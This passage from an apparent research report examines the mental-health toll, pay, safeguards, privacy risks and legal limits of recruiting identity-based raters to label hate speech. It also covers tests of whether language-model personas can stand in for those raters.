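Researchers know much more about moderators than about raters. In *Emotional Toll and Coping Strategies*, Al Emadi and Zaghouani (2024) set out to study people who label hate speech for research. They conclude from earlier literature that long exposure harms raters' mental and physical health. They also argue that raters have a harder job than moderators, because raters must read each text closely enough to choose among several labels. But they ran out of time to get ethics approval for interviews or surveys, so they collected no data from raters. Their conclusion rests largely on evidence about moderators, because they also found no earlier research on raters' well-being.

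Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) provide some of the best of that evidence in *I've Seen Enough*. They surveyed 166 moderators who worked for contractors outside the United States and studied 45 American tech workers. In both samples, about 26% of moderators had symptoms severe enough to suggest post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), and 42% to 49% had symptoms that suggested depression.

The American sample also included data labelers and support staff who did not expect to see much graphic material. In clinical interviews, the moderators' PTSD symptoms were 1.5 standard deviations more severe than this group's, and moderators were eight times as likely to have a current mood disorder. The sample had only 45 people in total, so the size of these gaps is uncertain. The moderators were also twice as likely to have ever had major depression, so some may have been more vulnerable before they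 took the job. Still, the comparison suggests that the danger comes from the material and the conditions of moderation rather than from labeling itself.

How often people see distressing material seems to matter. In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, moderators who saw it daily scored about 4.5 points higher on a measure of distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly, and 4.7 points higher than those who saw it even less often. The difference was almost entirely between daily and less frequent exposure, which is a reason to space out a rater's sessions. But the survey was done at one point in time, and people who are already distressed may find more of what they see distressing.

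Working conditions also matter. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 134 African moderators and found that 55% had at least moderate-to-severe distress. Interviews with 15 of them pointed to low pay, expired work permits and hostile workplaces. Former moderators were more distressed than current ones, which could mean that the harm lasts or that the worst affected leave. The distress rate was 78% among Meta's moderators and 47% among TikTok's, but all the Meta moderators had left the job, so the companies' practices may not explain the gap. The study recruited through moderators' online groups, which may have attracted people with grievances.

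These findings transfer only partly to specialized pools. Many moderators watch videos of murder or child abuse for months, while most raters read short texts for hours or days. Hateful text may still do harm. OSHwiki, an encyclopedia run by the EU's workplace safety agency, lists hateful content among the material that can produce symptoms comparable to PTSD. It also lists desensitization as a possible effect, which would harm raters and make their labels less reliable. In one large survey, participants who regularly witnessed abuse were less likely to call a comment toxic.

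None of these studies measures whether abuse harms members of the targeted group more than it harms other readers. Gauthier and colleagues tested predictors such as workload, empathy and coping style, but not whether the material attacked the moderator's own group.

Concern about exposure comes mainly from members of the targeted groups. *Queering the Audits* (Pranav, Valentine and colleagues, 2026) reports a workshop in which four queer participants spent half an hour examining a hypothetical project whose workers label hateful text. The participants worried that queer raters would face concentrated homophobic and transphobic abuse on top of the stress that stigma already causes. This is plausible, since an insult is harder to put aside when it also applies to the reader. But the work could also be easier for members of the group, who may be practiced at ignoring such insults or find purpose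 in helping to remove them.

To test whether raters are affected more by abuse aimed at their own group, researchers could have each rater spend one session on such abuse and another on equally severe abuse aimed at a different group, in random order, and measure mood and sleep after each. Comparing each rater's own results across the two sessions would keep differences in general resilience from distorting the findings.

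### Pay and safeguards

| Project | Pay | Measures that limit or ease exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pools | At least the local minimum wage | About 30% of comments likely toxic; a chatroom for support |
| Transphobia team | $20 an hour | Breaks, regular check-ins, freedom to stop without penalty |
| ModelCitizens | At least $16 an hour | About 49 ratings per person |
| *ALTO* | Paid | Trauma training; fewer items to label |
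| *Activating the Annotator* | 15–20 Canadian dollars an hour | Ten posts per person |

Google's promise could mean very low pay, since the federal minimum wage in 2022 was $7.25 an hour, although many states set a higher one. The $7 that Kennedy and colleagues paid for 26 comments comes to $8.57 an hour at the median pace. Because the sum was fixed, a worker who stopped to recover earned less per hour. Hourly pay that covers breaks removes this pressure to keep working. But a rater who needs the money may not feel free to quit, even if the rules say there is no penalty.

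To apply Google's limit on toxic comments, Goyal and colleagues relied on Perspective's scores, but Perspective missed some of the abuse that specialized raters were there to find. It gave the comment about the killer's race a score of 0.38, though every African American rater called the comment toxic. The limit also applied to the share of toxic comments, not the number each person read. In a pool of 100, each rater would have labeled 1,275 comments, about 380 of them likely to be toxic according to Perspective.

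The raters found much less toxicity. The African American pool's average score was on the toxic side for about 7% of comments, if the published percentages are shares of the whole dataset, as they appear to be. The material was therefore probably milder than one would expect from the 30% figure.

*ALTO* reduced the number of texts its raters had to label by using a model to help choose the 3,022 most useful of about 19,000 collected items. Before labeling began, a content moderation researcher taught the raters to recognize signs of trauma and to label in ways that reduce harm. Lameiro and colleagues explained the possible effects on well-being to each candidate before hiring and treated the raters as members of the research team, which gave them both support and influence.

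These measures are sensible, but the projects did not test whether they improve raters' well-being. The nearest tests involve moderators. In *HateBuffer*, Park et al. (2025) compared people who moderated comments through a system that hid the targets of hate and softened offensive wording with people who moderated without it. The system did not measurably improve participants' mood or reduce their fatigue, although in interviews they described it as a useful buffer. A specialized pool could hardly use this method, because its raters need to know whom a comment is about and how it was worded.

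Evidence on psychological support is mixed. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators in a resilience program for 18 months and found no significant increase in secondary trauma. The study had no comparable group outside the program, so it can't show that the program protected them. The moderators whom Abdelkadir and colleagues interviewed considered their employers' wellness programs inadequate. But in an earlier survey of moderators at an Asian contractor, which the same paper cites, 60.6% said such a service made them feel valued or heard.

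Limits on daily exposure have the best support, from the survey that linked distress to daily viewing, though no one has tested them experimentally on raters. A project could easily test training like *ALTO*'s by randomly delaying it for half the raters and comparing the two halves before the second half is trained.

### What raters disclose and who keeps it

To join a specialized pool, a person has to disclose that they belong to the group. Google told raters that their identity determined which pool they joined. It left this information with the company that recruited them, and the researchers received ratings under pseudonyms instead of names. But the recruiter still held what amounted to a list of LGBTQ workers, and a leak of that list could expose all of them at once.

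Suvarna and colleagues relied on answers that people had already given to Prolific, so the platform held the sensitive records. Secrecy is harder in a small team. The transphobia project's raters met the researchers and each other, and the published paper identifies everyone on the labeling team as trans or nonbinary, so anyone who learns that a person was on the team also learns this about them.

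Asking raters about their experiences can reveal even more than asking about their identity. Some raters in *Activating the Annotator* told the chatbot about discrimination or their insecure immigration status, and these messages passed through the servers of the outside companies that ran the language models. A project that uses guided recall therefore has to protect what raters disclose about their lives as well as their demographic data.

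*GENDIS* (2026) is a dataset of YouTube comments about gender from India, Kenya and Nigeria. Its raters could skip background questions and did not have to disclose any experience of gender-based harm, and the paper reports sensitive traits only for the whole group. These choices protect raters in small national panels, where age and religion might be enough to identify someone, but they also prevent other researchers from checking whether a particular experience explains a rater's labels.

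Some raters could go to prison if they were outed. Uganda, one of the 12 countries represented in the survey of African moderators, passed a law in 2023 that punishes gay sex with up to life imprisonment. Participants in the workshop run by Pranav and colleagues pointed out that queer raters in such countries can't explain their distress to a manager, organize with colleagues or go to court without putting themselves at risk. Confidentiality agreements isolate them further. Chatrooms and counselors are little help to raters who can't safely say what is wrong.

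In these places a company shouldn't keep a list of gay raters. It could work through a trusted local organization that confirms eligibility without passing on names, or recruit people from the same country who now live somewhere safer. Emigrants may not know the latest slang, but that is a less serious problem than a rater being prosecuted.

### Limits set by law

The law affects both the records a company keeps and the people it may turn away. In the EU, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing data that reveal racial or ethnic origin, religious belief or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. The exceptions include explicit consent and scientific research that has a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. Article 9 does not list gender identity, but records of a person's transition may count as health data, which it does cover.

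The rule still applies if "pool B" replaces "gay", because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that the protection extends to information from which someone could infer a person's sexual orientation. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, considers it problematic for employers to rely on the consent of current or future employees, because they may not feel free to refuse. A university that invites volunteers to a short study has a stronger case for relying on consent than a company that asks its own staff to join a pool.

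In the United States, the main obstacle is discrimination law. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 employees from hiring on the basis of race, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court ruled in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that firing someone for being gay or transgender is sex discrimination. The statute has a narrow exception for jobs that require a particular religion, sex or national origin, but none for race. A company that hired only African Americans as employees to rate comments couldn't use that exception.

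The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, said in 2025 guidance that the law has no exception for an employer's interest in diversity. The same year, the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, a case brought by a straight woman, that members of majority groups who sue for discrimination don't have to meet a higher standard of proof than anyone else.

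In the US, Title VII protects employees and job applicants from discrimination, but not independent contractors or ordinary research participants. A separate federal law, Section 1981, prohibits racial discrimination in contracts, so using contractors doesn't make selecting raters by race legally safe. European rules on selection by identity are more flexible. EU directives let countries permit hiring by race, religion or sexual orientation when the trait is a genuine and proportionate requirement of the job, and Britain's Equality Act has a similar exception. A company would still have to show that raters need the identity and not just the knowledge that often comes with it.

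That is a reason to test candidates for the knowledge itself. A recruiter who needs raters who understand African American English, or can explain what "41%" means in a transphobic post, can set a test that is open to everyone. This carries less legal risk and requires no record of anyone's race or orientation. It does not suit a project that aims to let the targeted group decide what harms it, because an outsider could pass the test.

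### Language models in place of raters

If a language model could answer as a member of the group would, no one would have to read the abuse or disclose anything. Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tested this on 1,200 ToxiGen posts about six groups. They told Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to act as a member of the targeted group, such as a Muslim, or as an outsider, such as a Catholic. A simple prompt only named the persona, while a more elaborate method gave the model a detailed character built with information from Wikipedia about the post's subject.

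The table averages the published results over the six groups. F1 here combines the scores for hateful and harmless posts.

| Persona | F1 | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.705 | 50% |
| Member of the group, simple prompt | 0.658 | 59% |
| Outsider, simple prompt | 0.630 | 64% |
| Member of the group, detailed character | 0.738 | 42% |
| Outsider, detailed character | 0.707 | 46% |

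With simple prompts, the member persona scored higher than the outsider persona for every group, but the model scored higher still with no persona. Detailed personas improved the results for both members and outsiders, so much of the gain may have come from the background information. On posts about Black people, the detailed White persona outscored the detailed Black persona, 0.857 to 0.809.

The characters could also be stereotypes. For a post hostile to immigrants, the system generated a devout rural Catholic who favors stricter border controls. A persona like this reflects how the model portrays a group, which may not match what its members think.

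Gajewska and colleagues scored every persona against ToxiGen's labels, which came from Mechanical Turk workers who weren't selected for belonging to the targeted group. A persona that accurately reproduced Muslims' views would therefore lose points wherever Muslims disagreed with those workers. ModelCitizens has labels from members of the targeted groups for posts from the same source, so researchers could use it to run a fairer test without exposing new raters to harmful content.

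Giorgi and colleagues compared simulated raters with the people they were meant to represent. For each of about 136,000 labels in the Kennedy corpus, they gave Solar, an open model, the traits of the person who had supplied the label and asked it to label the same comment. They tested whether personas with a given trait judged comments about a given target differently from personas without it. The trait made a significant difference in only 65 of 1,950 combinations, less than a tenth of the number found among the real raters.

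When a trait did affect the model's labels, it often did so in the wrong direction. In 36 combinations, both the people and the personas differed significantly from the others. Across these, the size and direction of the human differences had almost no correlation with those of the simulated ones (−0.105). Three other models gave similar results. In one exception, real and simulated men both labeled comments about gay people more harshly than others did.

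All these models are much weaker than those available in late 2026. A current model may recognize far more coded insults, but it wouldn't necessarily be better at predicting what a community thinks. The simulated Muslim migrant who relabeled the Brexit tweets resembled the control raters more than the immigrants. Until a persona matches real members on texts it hasn't seen, a company could use a model to reduce the number of texts the pool reads, but not to replace the pool.

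### Sending the pool fewer texts

A cheaper way to reduce raters' exposure is to send them only the texts for which their judgment might matter. If Google's LGBTQ pool had rated only the comments about LGBTQ people, its workload would have fallen by two thirds, to the 42,500 labels in the earlier example.

However, a mention of an identity in a comment only weakly predicts that raters will disagree. Google's African American and control pools differed by at least a point on about 13% of comments that mentioned an identity and 11% of those that did not. A filter based on group names would also miss posts such as the one about "males", which never mentions trans people but which the transphobia team labeled transphobic.

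Alternatively, ordinary raters could label everything and send only the comments they disagree on to the specialized pool. This fails when the ordinary raters all make the same mistake. No control rater objected to the comment about the killer's race, and all five condemned the sarcastic remark about who gets called a terrorist. Neither comment would have reached the African American raters, who unanimously disagreed with the control raters on both.

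Sending raters fewer texts doesn't reduce their exposure to abuse in proportion, either. Suppose a perfect filter had sent the African American raters only the 12.4% of comments on which they and the control pool disagreed. If the percentages are read as before, these raters would have read 88% fewer comments but still about two thirds of those they judged toxic. Because a shorter list can contain a much higher share of toxic comments, a project should mix in harmless texts or limit the length of each session.

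The easiest texts to remove are threats and slurs that everyone recognizes as abuse. They are among the most unpleasant to read, and the pool's opinion is unlikely to change their labels. Some caution is still needed, because the control raters in the Brexit study did not consider it hateful to call a refugee a "savage".

Combining filters with random checks would avoid the worst gaps. Suppose filters select 1,000 of the 8,500 comments about LGBTQ people, and the company adds a random 5% of the remaining 7,500. The pool would then rate 1,375 comments, and each of its 50 members would label about 138 instead of 850. The random sample would show how often the filters miss something important, and the company could enlarge it if misses were common.
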